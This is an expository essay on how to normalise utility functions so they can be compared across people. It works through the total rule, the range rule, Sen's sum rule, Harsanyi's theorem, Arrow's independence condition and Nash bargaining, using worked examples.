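# How to normalise utility functions for comparison between people when totals can be negative or zero

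## What a utility function leaves open, and why dividing by its total fails

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use these functions to describe what individuals want, and many would also like to add them across people to work out which outcome is best for the group. However, infinitely many utility functions fit one person's preferences. They differ in their unit and in where their zero lies, but all represent the preferences equally well. Adding therefore requires first choosing one function for each person, and a normalisation rule is a fixed procedure for making that choice.

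The simplest way to normalise utility functions is to divide each one by the sum of its values over all outcomes. When that sum is negative, the division reverses the person's preferences, and when it is zero, the division is undefined. Both failures are easy to patch, but most of the easy patches don't fix the deeper fault that causes them.

### From gambles to numbers

Numbers that only rank outcomes can't be meaningfully added, because the gaps between them are arbitrary. Bonanno's game theory textbook (2015) gives the example of Sarah, a game show contestant who may win $100,000, $50,000 or nothing. If she is selfish and greedy, she ranks the prizes in that order, and the numbers 3, 2, 1 record her ranking as well as 1000, 2, 1 do. To learn how much more she values one prize than another, someone has to offer her gambles, such as a choice between $50,000 for certain and an even chance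 of $100,000 or nothing. Bonanno therefore separates games with ordinal payoffs, in which players only rank outcomes, from games with cardinal payoffs, in which they also rank lotteries over outcomes.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the theory of such lotteries in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and the numbers it yields are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* bases the theory on four axioms. In their usual form, the first two require that the person can compare any two gambles and that these comparisons are transitive. The third requires that, of three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. The fourth requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble,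 in the same proportion, never changes which of them is better. If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function whose expected values rank every gamble as the person does.

Suppose there are four outcomes, A, B, C and D, and a person, Ana, who likes A best, C and D equally, and B slightly more than C and D. We give A a utility of 1, and C and D a utility of 0. To find B's utility, we offer Ana a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and B when p is close to 0, and at some point in between she is indifferent. If that point is p = 0.1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so B must also have a utility of 0.1. Ana's utility function over (A, B, C, D) is then (1, 0.1, 0, 0) or, in a unit one tenth the size, (10, 1, 0, 0). A second person, Ben, is indifferent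 between B and C, and likes both more than A and D, which he also likes equally. His function is (0, 10, 10, 0).

How much freedom is left? Let v be any other function whose expected values rank Ana's gambles correctly. If she is indifferent between an outcome o and a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability p and her worst otherwise, v has to give the two the same value:

v(o) = p · v(best) + (1 − p) · v(worst) = a · p + b,

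where a = v(best) − v(worst), which is positive, and b = v(worst). So every function that fits Ana's preferences comes from the original one by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. The converse holds too: such a transformation changes all expected values in the same way and leaves their order alone.

Temperature scales have the same structure. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the size of a degree and the position of zero, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale, but if one temperature rise is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Ana's preferences likewise fix the ratio between two gaps in her utility (A is nine times as far above B as B is above C), but not the size of any gap or the level of any outcome. *zero utils why utility wants to be additive*, a post on the Effective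 Altruism Forum, concludes that rescaling or shifting a utility function should make no difference if the function only describes how an agent acts.

Ana chooses among gambles in exactly the same way whether her utilities are (10, 1, 0, 0) or (1,000,010, 1,000,001, 1,000,000, 1,000,000), so her preferences don't determine where zero lies. *mathematical measures of optimization power*, a LessWrong post, objects that nobody would put a stubbed toe at 1,000,000 units of utility and a new car at 1,002,000, and suggests that an agent with no resources sits at an intrinsic zero. Perhaps there is such a point for welfare, or for the power to get things done, but it has to come from some source other than her preferences.

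### Units for sums, zeros for levels

Add Ana's and Ben's numbers as first written, and A gets 10 while B gets 11. Now add 90 to all of Ben's numbers. A gets 100 and B gets 101, and B still leads by 1. The reason is that a comparison of two sums depends only on differences,

[u_Ana(A) + u_Ben(A)] − [u_Ana(B) + u_Ben(B)] = [u_Ana(A) − u_Ana(B)] + [u_Ben(A) − u_Ben(B)],

and a constant added to Ben's function cancels out of each of his differences. Changes of unit do not cancel. Divide Ben's numbers by ten instead, and A gets 10 against 2 for B. A group that ranks outcomes by sums therefore needs a common unit for its members, and can leave their zeros wherever they happen to lie.

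Other principles require more. Suppose the group wants to make its worst-off member as well off as possible. On the original numbers, the worst-off person has 0 under A (Ben) and 1 under B (Ana), so the group picks B. Add 90 to Ben's numbers and Ana becomes the worst-off person in both outcomes, with 10 under A and 1 under B, so the group picks A. Saying that one person is worse off than another means comparing their levels, which with numbers like these requires a common zero as well as a common unit.

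Theories of social choice, the field that studies how to get from individual preferences to a collective ranking, differ over how much comparison between people they assume is possible. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, looks for a position between models that assume precise comparisons and models that allow none. He observes that without any comparisons, all Pareto-efficient outcomes are equally desirable. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

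For Ana and Ben, that verdict rules out C and D but doesn't decide between A and B. B is as good as C for Ben and better for Ana, and B is better than D for both of them. In the original numbers, Ana prefers A to B by 9 and Ben prefers B to A by 10, so which option has the higher sum depends on the exchange rate between their units. A normalisation rule sets that rate by dividing each person's function by a number, called here the scale factor. B has the higher sum exactly when 10 divided by Ben's scale factor exceeds 9 divided by Ana's, that is, when his scale factor is less than 10/9 of hers.

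### The total rule and the exchange on LessWrong

The total rule divides each person's utility function by the sum of its values over all outcomes, so that each person's values add up to 1. This is appealing because everyone seems to receive the same amount of utility to spread over the outcomes. The rule also solves half of the problem, because it removes the arbitrary unit. If a utility function is multiplied by 7, its total is also multiplied by 7, and the 7 cancels in the division.

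Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, discussed the problems with dividing by the total. One proposed combining two utility functions fairly by multiplying each by a constant that makes its sum over all outcomes equal 1, then adding the results. Another replied that if the sum is negative (or the integral, where outcomes form a continuum), the multiplication reverses the agent's utility, and that a sum of zero is worse still.

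The proposer granted both points but suggested ways around them, which satisfied the objector. The proposer imagined two people about to specify what a super-intelligence should aim at, and thought that people writing down their own functions could easily avoid a negative total. A total of exactly zero seemed to the proposer so improbable that someone pressed for time could ignore it. The proposer later added to the same comment that any preferences fit some function with all its values between 0 and 1, so one could consider only functions of that kind. For example, the worst outcome could get 0 and the best outcome 1. If the person is indifferent between some other outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, that outcome would get the value p.

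Part of this answer works, and it helps to see first what it has to cure.

### One set of preferences, five results

Ben's preferences fit the function (0, 10, 10, 0) plus any constant k. There are four outcomes, so the constant raises his total from 20 to 20 + 4k, while the gap between B and A stays at 10. After the division that gap is

10 / (20 + 4k).

Nothing about Ben varies here except the position of a zero that he never chose, and this is what becomes of him:

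| Ben's function over (A, B, C, D) | Total | After division | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 10, 0) | 20 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (−10, 0, 0, −10) | −20 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| (−5, 5, 5, −5) | 0 | none | undefined |
| (−4.9, 5.1, 5.1, −4.9) | 0.4 | (−12.25, 12.75, 12.75, −12.25) | 25 |
| (90, 100, 100, 90) | 380 | (0.237, 0.263, 0.263, 0.237) | 0.026 |

Ana's total is 11, so dividing by it turns her function into (0.909, 0.091, 0, 0), with a gap of 0.818 between A and B. When her normalised utilities are added to those of the first Ben in the table, A wins by 0.909 to 0.591.

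With (−10, 0, 0, −10), the sign flip occurs. The combined scores are 1.409 for A, 0.091 for B, 0 for C and 0.5 for D. A still wins, so checking only the winner would not reveal the problem. But the procedure is meant to give weight to what people want, and it now ranks D above B although Ana and Ben both prefer B to D.

A total of exactly zero is an isolated accident, as the LessWrong proposer supposed, but totals near zero are not, and they also cause trouble. At a total of 0.4, Ben's gap between A and B is about thirty times Ana's, and the group does whatever Ben likes. If we subtract a further 0.2 from each of his numbers, giving (−5.1, 4.9, 4.9, −5.1), his total becomes −0.4 and his gap goes from 25 to −25. His influence is as large as before but now works entirely against him. People who write their own functions can keep their totals positive, but that doesn't solve the problem, because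 Ben does best by choosing a total just above zero.

Ben, at the other end of the table, has almost no influence because his total is large and positive. His preferences aren't reversed and the division is defined, so the rule must have a more basic fault. A function's total is the number of outcomes multiplied by their average utility, so dividing by the total makes a person's influence depend on how far their average utility lies from zero, and the position of zero is arbitrary. The same dependence reverses preferences when the average is negative and leaves the division undefined when the average is zero.

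The dependence can also change the group's choice when all the values are non-negative. If we keep Ben's values at (0, 10, 10, 0) and add 10 to each of Ana's, hers become (20, 11, 10, 10), with a total of 51. Her normalised gap between A and B shrinks from 0.818 to 9/51, or 0.176. Ben's is still 0.5, so the group switches from A to B even though neither person's preferences have changed.

The choice of zero matters when a utility function is divided by its total, because it changes the divisor. In a LessWrong discussion in August 2025, one participant described a version of this rule that weights each outcome by its probability and divides by the resulting expected utility, and remarked that there is no need to normalise the offset. That is true for the final addition, where the offset doesn't affect how the sums rank the options. But adding a constant b to the function also adds b to the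 expected utility used as the divisor. This changes the function's unit, which can change the ranking.

### Repairs that leave the zero where it was

The quickest repair is to divide by the absolute value of the total. Ben's (−10, 0, 0, −10) then becomes (−0.5, 0, 0, −0.5), which keeps his preferences in the right order and has the same gap of 0.5 that (0, 10, 10, 0) gives. But (−5, 5, 5, −5) still has a total of zero, so it can't be normalised, and the gap becomes very large when the total is just above or below zero. Totals of 0.4 and −0.4 each give a gap of 25. The gap for (90, 100, 100, 90) also still shrinks.

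A better attempt divides by the sum of the absolute values. This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if every value is zero, so it avoids both failures from the LessWrong exchange. When tried on Ben alone, it even seems to solve the problem completely. For (0, 10, 10, 0), (−10, 0, 0, −10), (−5, 5, 5, −5) and (−4.9, 5.1, 5.1, −4.9), the sum is 20 every time, and his normalised gap is always 0.5.

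This is luck, because Ben has two outcomes at the top of his range and two at the bottom. As long as zero lies between them, a shift adds as much to the absolute values of one pair as it takes from the other. If zero lies outside his range, as in (90, 100, 100, 90), the divisor is 380 again. Ana's utilities lack this symmetry. Her divisor is 11 for (10, 1, 0, 0), but subtracting 5 from each utility gives (5, −4, −5, −5) and a divisor of 19. Her gap between A and B then falls from 0.818 to 0.474, just below Ben's 0.5, so subtracting a constant changes the group's choice from A to B. The repair removes the spectacular errors but leaves this one, which is arguably worse because it is harder to notice.

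Another idea is to scale gains and losses separately, so that the best outcome is 1, the worst is −1 and zero stays at zero. This can change the preferences that the utilities represent, because multiplying gains and losses by different factors is not an affine transformation. For example, someone with utilities −1, 0 and 10 for three outcomes prefers an even chance of the best and the worst (expected utility 4.5) to the middle outcome for certain. After separate scaling the utilities are −1, 0 and 1, so the even chance is worth 0, the same as the middle outcome, and the preference is lost.

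Requiring all values to lie between 0 and 1 fails like the other proposals. Ben's preferences fit both (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1), which totals 2, and (0.9, 0.91, 0.91, 0.9), which totals 3.62. After division by the total, the gap between his best and worst outcomes is 0.4 for the first function and less than 0.003 for the second. Every value is positive, but the zero is still arbitrary. Requiring the worst outcome to be exactly 0 and the best exactly 1 does succeed, because it ties the zero to the person's own preferences. This amounts to the range rule, and dividing the result by its total gives Sen's sum rule.

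### What a scale factor has to satisfy

It is possible to say in general which divisors are safe. Write s(u) for the scale factor that a rule computes from a utility function u. Three conditions suffice:

- Shift: s(u + b) = s(u) for every constant b.
- Proportion: s(a · u) = a · s(u) for every positive number a.
- Positivity: s(u) is greater than 0 unless the person is indifferent among all outcomes.

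To see why, take two functions, u and v, that represent the same preferences of a person who is not wholly indifferent. By the uniqueness result v = a · u + b for some positive a. Shift removes the b and proportion brings out the a, so s(v) = a · s(u). Therefore

v / s(v) = (a · u + b) / (a · s(u)) = u / s(u) + b / (a · s(u)).

The last term is the same for every outcome, so the normalised versions differ by at most a constant, whichever function one starts from, and the gaps between outcomes are the same. When the group adds its members' functions, each constant shifts the total for every outcome by the same amount, which leaves comparisons between outcomes unchanged. The same holds for gambles, because the expected value of a constant is that constant. Because the divisor is positive, the division is always possible and preserves the order of each person's preferences.

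Shift and proportion are also necessary for any divisor s that gives the same normalised gaps whichever function represents a person's preferences. Suppose the person is not indifferent between two outcomes, and the gap between them is g in u and therefore a · g in a · u + b. For the normalised gaps to agree, a · g / s(a · u + b) must equal g / s(u), so s(a · u + b) = a · s(u). Setting a = 1 gives the shift condition, and setting b = 0 gives proportion.

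The total and its absolute value both satisfy proportion but violate shift and positivity. The sum of absolute values satisfies proportion and positivity but violates shift. One can fix all three rules by measuring each outcome's utility from a point that moves with the function, such as the person's lowest or average utility, instead of from zero. The sum of absolute distances from the average meets all three conditions, and so does the standard deviation, which is the divisor in the variance rule. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends the variance rule as the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say.

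A group that compares levels of utility must also deal with the leftover constant, because it affects those comparisons. The group can subtract a reference value m(u) before dividing by s(u), provided that m(a · u + b) = a · m(u) + b. The worst, best and average values all meet this condition. The result, (u − m(u)) / s(u), is the same function however the person's preferences are written. The algebra does not establish whether two people's worst outcomes are equally bad for them.

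Zero sometimes has a meaning independent of the preferences, for instance when it stands for receiving nothing in a division of goods. This can make the total a reasonable divisor in research on voting and resource allocation, where Aziz (2019) found a focus on welfare under normalised utilities. Zero is then no longer arbitrary, but dividing by a negative total still reverses a person's preferences, and someone can have a negative total because most outcomes really are worse for them than nothing. The rule therefore also needs the values to be non-negative, with at least one above zero.

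The three conditions rule out bad divisors but do not identify a best one. If two scale factors meet the conditions, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. Two acceptable rules can give different ratios of Ben's scale factor to Ana's, and so rank A and B differently, even though neither rule can be faulted for depending on an arbitrary zero.

### The person who is indifferent to everything

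Positivity has to exempt a person who is indifferent among all outcomes. That person's function assigns every outcome the same number, as in (3, 3, 3, 3), so by the shift condition it has the same scale factor as (0, 0, 0, 0). Doubling (0, 0, 0, 0) leaves it unchanged, but proportion requires its scale factor to double, so the scale factor must be zero. Every rule that satisfies shift and proportion therefore gives this person a scale factor of zero, and the division fails as it did for Ben at (−5, 5, 5, −5).

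The resemblance is superficial, because Ben at that point still prefers B and C to A and D, and a rule that cannot normalise his function loses those preferences. The indifferent person has no preferences to lose, so we can simply stipulate a function of (0, 0, 0, 0), or any other constant, which adds the same amount to every outcome and changes no comparison. If Ana and Ben had a companion who was indifferent between the four outcomes, they could leave the companion out of the sum and reach the same decision.

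The functions (0, 0.001, 0.001, 0) and (0, 10, 10, 0) represent the same preferences over every gamble, because the unit is arbitrary and multiplying the first by 10,000 gives the second. Proportion gives a person with the first function exactly as much influence as Ben, who has the second, while a person at (0, 0, 0, 0) has none. This jump seems awkward because the first person looks almost indifferent. But choices among these four outcomes and the gambles on them cannot distinguish someone who hardly cares from someone who cares a great deal. A rule that tells them apart needs some other kind of information.

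## The zero-to-one scale and Sen's sum rule, 1944 to 1970

A safe scale factor lets Ana and Ben add their utilities, but it doesn't justify adding them rather than, say, multiplying them. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi justified adding by showing that a few assumptions about gambles lead to a sum. He granted that critics had discredited the older view of social welfare as a sum of utilities that anyone can measure and compare by intuition. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing that sum with a function of whatever form suits one's own values.

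### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the theorem for a finite list of outcomes and the gambles over them, with three assumptions:

- The preferences of each member, and those of the group, satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too. This is the strong Pareto condition.
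- For each member there is a pair of gambles between which that member is not indifferent but everyone else is. Harsanyi relied on this without stating it.

It follows that the group's utility for any gamble p is a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

W(p) = w₁ · u₁(p) + … + wₙ · uₙ(p) + c,

in which every weight is positive. Once someone has chosen the functions W and u₁ to uₙ, only one set of weights fits.

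Ana and Ben, with utilities of (10, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10, 0) over (A, B, C, D), meet the third assumption, because only Ana cares whether the group gets B or C and only Ben cares whether it gets C or D. To see how the sum arises, compare two gambles. The first gives B with probability 10/11 and D otherwise, and the second gives C with probability 10/11 and A otherwise. Each gamble is worth 10/11 to Ana and 100/11 to Ben. Both of them are therefore indifferent, and so the group must be indifferent as well, which means that

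10 · W(B) + W(D) = 10 · W(C) + W(A), or W(A) − W(D) = 10 · [W(B) − W(C)].

Ana's utility gap between A and D is also ten times her gap between B and C, and Ben is indifferent between A and D and between B and C. So when only Ana's interests are at stake, the group's utility gaps must be in the same proportions as hers.

Now write w_Ana for what the group gains when Ana gains one unit, which is W(B) − W(C), and w_Ben for what it gains when Ben gains one unit, which is [W(C) − W(D)] / 10. The Pareto condition makes both positive. The choice between A and B comes down to

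W(A) − W(B) = 9 · w_Ana − 10 · w_Ben.

With equal weights the group picks B, and if Ana's weight is twice Ben's it picks A. Both groups satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Equal weights don't mean anything by themselves either, because if we rewrite Ben's utilities as (0, 100, 100, 0), his weight must fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the group's preferences the same. Dividing Ana's and Ben's functions by their scale factors and adding the results is the same as weighting the original functions by 1/s_Ana and 1/s_Ben. So the theorem gives the group a reason to add utilities, but someone still has to choose a normalisation rule or set the weights directly.

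The theorem leaves a planner a great deal of freedom in choosing the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that the planner may almost ignore people whose tastes the planner considers bad, or give extra weight to people with unusual preferences to protect minorities. The weights can even be negative if we weaken the Pareto condition so that the group only has to be indifferent when all its members are. Negative weights would bring back the sign flip.

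Amartya Sen raised a more fundamental doubt in 1976, which John Weymark later formalised. Cubing each gamble's expected utility doesn't change how the gambles rank, so the cubes represent the same preferences. But if we use the cubes to measure people's welfare, the group no longer ranks gambles by a weighted sum of welfare. Harsanyi's result therefore supports utilitarianism only if differences in expected utility are the right measure of how much people gain and lose.

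### Zero for the worst outcome, one for the best

The range rule sets the weights by treating the distance from a person's worst outcome to their best as equally large for everyone. It replaces each function u with

(u(o) − min u) / (max u − min u).

The scale factor, max u − min u, meets all three conditions for a safe divisor, so it avoids both of the total rule's failures.

To find an outcome's normalised value, compare it with a gamble between the person's best and worst outcomes. The value is the probability of the best outcome that makes the gamble as good for the person as the outcome itself, which for Ana and B is 0.1. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by the difference between two such probabilities, which they liken to a premium that the person is willing to give up in chances of the best outcome. On this measure, Ana prefers A to B with strength 0.9, and Ben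 prefers B to A with strength 1. Their normalised functions are (1, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which sum to 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, so the group picks B.

The idea of using indifference probabilities in this way dates from the start of modern utility theory in 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern considered three outcomes that someone ranks from first to third, and a gamble on the first and third that the person finds exactly as good as the second. They thought it plausible that the probability in this gamble measures how the person's preference for the first outcome over the second compares with their preference for the second over the third. This compares two gaps in one person's utility. Comparing Ana's gaps with Ben's also requires assuming that going from worst to best matters as much for her as for him.

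Few early writers thought observation could establish such a premise. Lionel Robbins, an economist sceptical of comparisons between people, wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration. Karni and Weymark accept this, and present their use of the zero-to-one scale as a normative judgement to treat people as if their capacities were equal even when they are not.

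In their 1957 book on game theory, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that the freedom to choose a zero is of no real concern in applications of utility theory, but that "the arbitrary unit of measurement gives trouble". This is right when comparing sums, because the zeros cancel. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, reply that the zero also matters when we express an outcome's shortfall as a fraction of the best possible total, because adding a constant to all the totals changes the fraction.

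### Arrow and the outcome that nobody would choose

Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, had by then laid down a condition that the range rule violates, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he required that a group's choice from a set of outcomes depend only on how its members rank the outcomes in that set. Suppose voters have handed in their rankings of the candidates and one candidate then dies. Arrow thought the community should strike the dead candidate's name from the rankings. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day.

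He illustrated the danger with a voting method common in clubs. Three voters rank four candidates, and a candidate gets 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a fourth. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w and the other ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points against 8 for z. If y withdraws and the voters score the remaining three candidates from 3 down to 1, x and z tie at 7. The withdrawal changes the result even though all three voters had ranked y below x.

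The same thing happens to Ana and Ben under the range rule. Add an outcome E, worth 0 to Ana and −90 to Ben. Nobody has reason to choose it, because Ben likes every other outcome better and Ana likes every other outcome at least as much. Ana's normalised values don't change, but Ben's range grows from 10 to 100, and his values over (A, B, C, D, E) become (0.9, 1, 1, 0.9, 0). The sums are now 1.9 for A and 1.1 for B, so the group switches to A. A much smaller loss for Ben would also cause the switch, because his normalised gap between B and A falls below Ana's 0.9 once E is worth less than about −1.11 to him, slightly below the 0 he assigns to A and D.

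In his 1951 book, Arrow called summing utilities on the zero-to-one scale "extremely unsatisfactory". Gonczarowski and Segev explain that he objected that adding or removing outcomes like E can change the group's ranking of the others.

The group could ignore E by recomputing the scale for only the available outcomes. If only A and B are available, Ana's range is the gap between A and B, and so is Ben's. Both gaps become 1, so A and B tie. On any pair of outcomes, the range rule computed this way counts how many people prefer each one. This is majority voting, and it leads to the paradox with which Arrow began his article. One voter ranks disarmament above cold war above hot war, a second ranks cold war above hot war above disarmament, and a third ranks hot war above disarmament above cold war. By two votes to one, disarmament beats cold war, cold war beats hot war, and hot war beats disarmament.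 *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* contains a proof that any rule of this statistical kind can produce such a cycle if it is recomputed for each choice.

Arrow used only rankings because he assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics. His theorem concerns methods that turn members' rankings of three or more outcomes into a group ranking. Any such method must violate independence if it works for all possible rankings, follows the members when they are unanimous and has no dictator. As Börgers and Choo recount, Sen proved that the problem remains even if the method also uses preferences over gambles, which reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Independence requires the group to rank each pair of outcomes using only information about that pair. With only two outcomes, any strict preference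 can be represented by assigning 1 to the preferred outcome and 0 to the other, so there is no second gap to compare with the first.

This greatly weakens Arrow's objection as a case against the range rule specifically. Any normalisation rule computed from people's preferences must give up either independence or one of the other conditions, so the range rule's rivals face the same choice. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) contains one of several later results that single out the range rule. It opens with a quotation saying that comparisons between people drawn from their preferences must violate independence.

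Others think Arrow's condition was a mistake from the start. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines having to choose between x and y for five children, four of whom prefer x. He then learns that x would give those four 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, and would leave the fifth to die of an illness that y would cure. No child's ranking has changed, but he switches to y at once.

The range rule can reproduce his switch only if we add an outcome that nobody would choose. With only x and y, every child has a gap of 1, so x wins by four to one. Suppose we add an outcome in which all five children die. The children's feelings about this outcome supply the missing information. The difference between 1,000 and 1,001 toys shrinks to almost nothing on the first four children's scales, while the fifth child's gap stays at 1, so y wins.

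Pearce also gives a formal argument, in which an observer starts out uncertain about what each outcome would be like for each person, hears only their rankings, and updates her beliefs. If she treats people alike and follows them when they are unanimous, Arrow's theorem implies that she must violate independence. On this view, the dead candidate can no longer win, but the voters' rankings of that candidate still give information about them. Hildreth had already objected in 1953 that any method without a dictator uses rankings to make comparisons between people, which Arrow wanted independence to prevent. Arrow gradually became less insistent on the condition.

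Pearce's reasoning makes it reasonable to take E into account, but it doesn't justify how the range rule does so. Ben's horror of E may show that the choice between A and B matters little to him, or that he can suffer far more than Ana can and the choice matters to him as much as ever. His preferences are the same in both cases. Applying the range rule always means assuming the first interpretation, and a single outcome can then shrink all his other gaps to a tenth of their size.

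Gonczarowski and Segev propose a repair that computes each person's range only over the Pareto-efficient outcomes and gambles, so that adding or deleting an outcome like E has no effect. For Ana and Ben, the efficient possibilities are A, B and the gambles between them. Ana's utility varies by 9 over these and Ben's by 10. Dividing by these ranges makes the gap between A and B equal to 1 for each of them, so the group is indifferent. With two people, the two ends of the efficient set, where one person does best and the other worst, always tie, and only a compromise between them can score higher. The repair removes Arrow's example but gives a third answer to whether the group should choose A or B.

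### Sen's equally symmetric rule

Sen had raised a different objection to the range rule in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He called it dubious to argue that the rule is fair because everyone gets the same 0 and the same 1, since "there are other systems with comparable symmetry" (reprinted in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*). His example was a rule that sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and makes the values of all their outcomes sum to 1.

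To apply this rule, first subtract the lowest utility from every value, and then divide by the total of what remains. With n outcomes, the scale factor is

s(u) = Σ [u(o) − min u] = n · (mean u − min u).

An average is never below the lowest value, so this number cannot be negative. It is zero only when all the values are equal, meaning the person is indifferent between all the outcomes. Adding a constant to u raises the mean and the minimum equally, so it does not change their difference. Multiplying u by a positive number multiplies the difference by the same number. Sen's sum rule therefore meets all three conditions for a safe scale factor. Like the total rule, it has the appeal of giving everyone one unit of utility to spread over the outcomes, but it measures that unit from each person's own worst outcome. If everyone judges the same list of outcomes, n is the same for everyone, so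 only the difference between mean and minimum matters.

Ana's and Ben's original functions already have a lowest value of 0, so Sen's rule gives the same values as the total rule, and the group picks A by 0.909 to 0.591. Under the range rule it picked B. Neither result depends on an arbitrary zero or unit, and both people's preferences keep their original order.

The two rules give different results because Ben is easier to please. Both people have a range of 10, so the range rule gives them the same scale factor. But Ben is fully satisfied with two of the four outcomes, B and C, so Sen's rule splits his one unit between them, while Ana gets almost nothing from three of the outcomes. B has the higher sum only if Ben's scale factor is less than 10/9 of Ana's, and under Sen's rule it is 20/11 of hers.

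With longer lists the difference can become extreme. Suppose there are 100 outcomes. One person longs for a single outcome and is indifferent among the other 99, while another dreads a single outcome and is equally happy with the other 99. Under the range rule, each has a gap of 1 between best and worst. Under Sen's rule, the first person has a gap of 1 and the second a gap of 1/99, so giving the first person the outcome they long for counts 99 times as much as sparing the second the outcome they dread. It is hard to see why fairness would require that.

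One can also reverse Sen's construction. In 2013 the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, writing about how to weigh competing moral theories, asked why anyone should equalise the distance from minimum to maximum rather than from mean to maximum. Dividing by the distance from mean to maximum makes the person who dreads one outcome 99 times as influential as the person who longs for one. That distance is 10 − 2.75 = 7.25 for Ana and 10 − 5 = 5 for Ben, and the group switches back to B. Each of these rules treats Ana and Ben alike by applying the same formula to both, so symmetry cannot settle which formula to use. Sen offered his rule to make that point, as a counterexample to the claim of special fairness.

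Arrow's objection also applies to Sen's rule, which is sensitive to some outcomes that make no difference to the range rule. Suppose we add an outcome F, worth 8 to Ana and 0 to Ben, to the original four. Ben is indifferent between F and A, and Ana prefers A, so F is another outcome that nobody needs to consider. F lies within both people's ranges, so the group still picks B under the range rule. Under Sen's rule, Ana's total rises from 11 to 19 and her gap between A and B falls from 0.818 to 0.474. Ben's gap is still 0.5, so the group moves from A to B. A single extreme outcome can distort the range rule, but Sen's rule also depends on how many middling outcomes are on the list.

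The workaround in the LessWrong exchange, a zero-to-one scale followed by division by the total, is the same rule. Written out, the division is

If a person's utilities are put on the zero-to-one scale and then divided by their sum over all options, the range max u − min u cancels: [(u(o) − min u) / (max u − min u)] / Σ [(u − min u) / (max u − min u)] = (u(o) − min u) / Σ (u − min u).

The range cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving Sen's sum rule. The workaround works because it sets the worst outcome to exactly 0, which making the values positive would not ensure. But Ana's and Ben's utilities could already be added safely after the first step, when B had the higher sum. Dividing by the total afterwards fixes no further problem and changes the group's choice to A.

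## Rules that need no common unit, from 1950

The range rule and Sen's sum rule both fix an exchange rate between Ana's unit and Ben's before adding. If the group multiplies gains instead, it doesn't need an exchange rate, because changing one person's unit changes every product in the same proportion. Multiplying does require a baseline for measuring gains, and if the baseline is badly placed, the problems with negative and zero values return.

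### The largest product of gains

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash considered two people who can both gain from an agreement and who know what will happen if they don't reach one. That fallback is the baseline, which writers on bargaining call the disagreement point. Among the agreements that leave neither person worse off than the baseline d, Nash's solution is the one with the largest product of gains,

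[u_Ana(o) − u_Ana(d)] · [u_Ben(o) − u_Ben(d)].

If we rewrite Ben's utilities as (0, 100, 100, 0), his gains and every product become ten times as large, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Adding a constant to his function changes u_Ben(o) and u_Ben(d) equally, so his gains stay the same. Once the baseline is fixed, the product rule therefore selects the same agreement whichever functions represent Ana's and Ben's preferences.

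Suppose that D happens if they fail to agree, and that they can agree on a lottery with probability p of A and otherwise B. D is worth 0 to both, so Ana gains 1 + 9p and Ben gains 10(1 − p). The product is

10(1 + 9p)(1 − p),

which rises until p = 4/9 and then falls. Ana ends up with a gain of 5 and Ben with about 5.56. At that point, moving one more percentage point of probability to A would raise Ana's gain by 1.8% and lower Ben's by 1.8%. So the rule does trade one person's gains against the other's, but it compares percentages, which have no unit.

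*Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) argues that utilities in Nash's rule can be rescaled but not shifted by a constant. This is true if the baseline stays at zero when the utilities shift. For example, if we add 10 to all of Ana's utilities and multiply without subtracting her new baseline of 10, the product is largest at p = 0, which means B for certain. Subtracting the new baseline cancels the added 10, so the result doesn't change.

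Nash had a better argument for the product than its indifference to units. He laid down four conditions and proved that only the product rule meets them all:

- The solution is Pareto-efficient.
- It doesn't depend on the unit or zero of either person's function.
- It gives both people the same gain if their positions are interchangeable.
- It stays the same if agreements that the two would not have chosen become unavailable.

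Ana and Ben's case shows how the proof works. Dividing Ana's gains by 5 and Ben's by 50/9 makes the lottery with p = 4/9 worth 1 to each. A is then worth 2 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and B is worth 0.2 to Ana and 1.8 to Ben, so no available agreement gives them more than 2 in total. If they could have any pair of non-negative gains with a total of at most 2, their positions would be interchangeable, and an efficient solution would have to give each of them 1. Some of these pairs aren't available, but the one that gives each of them 1 is, so by the last condition it remains the solution when the unavailable pairs are removed.

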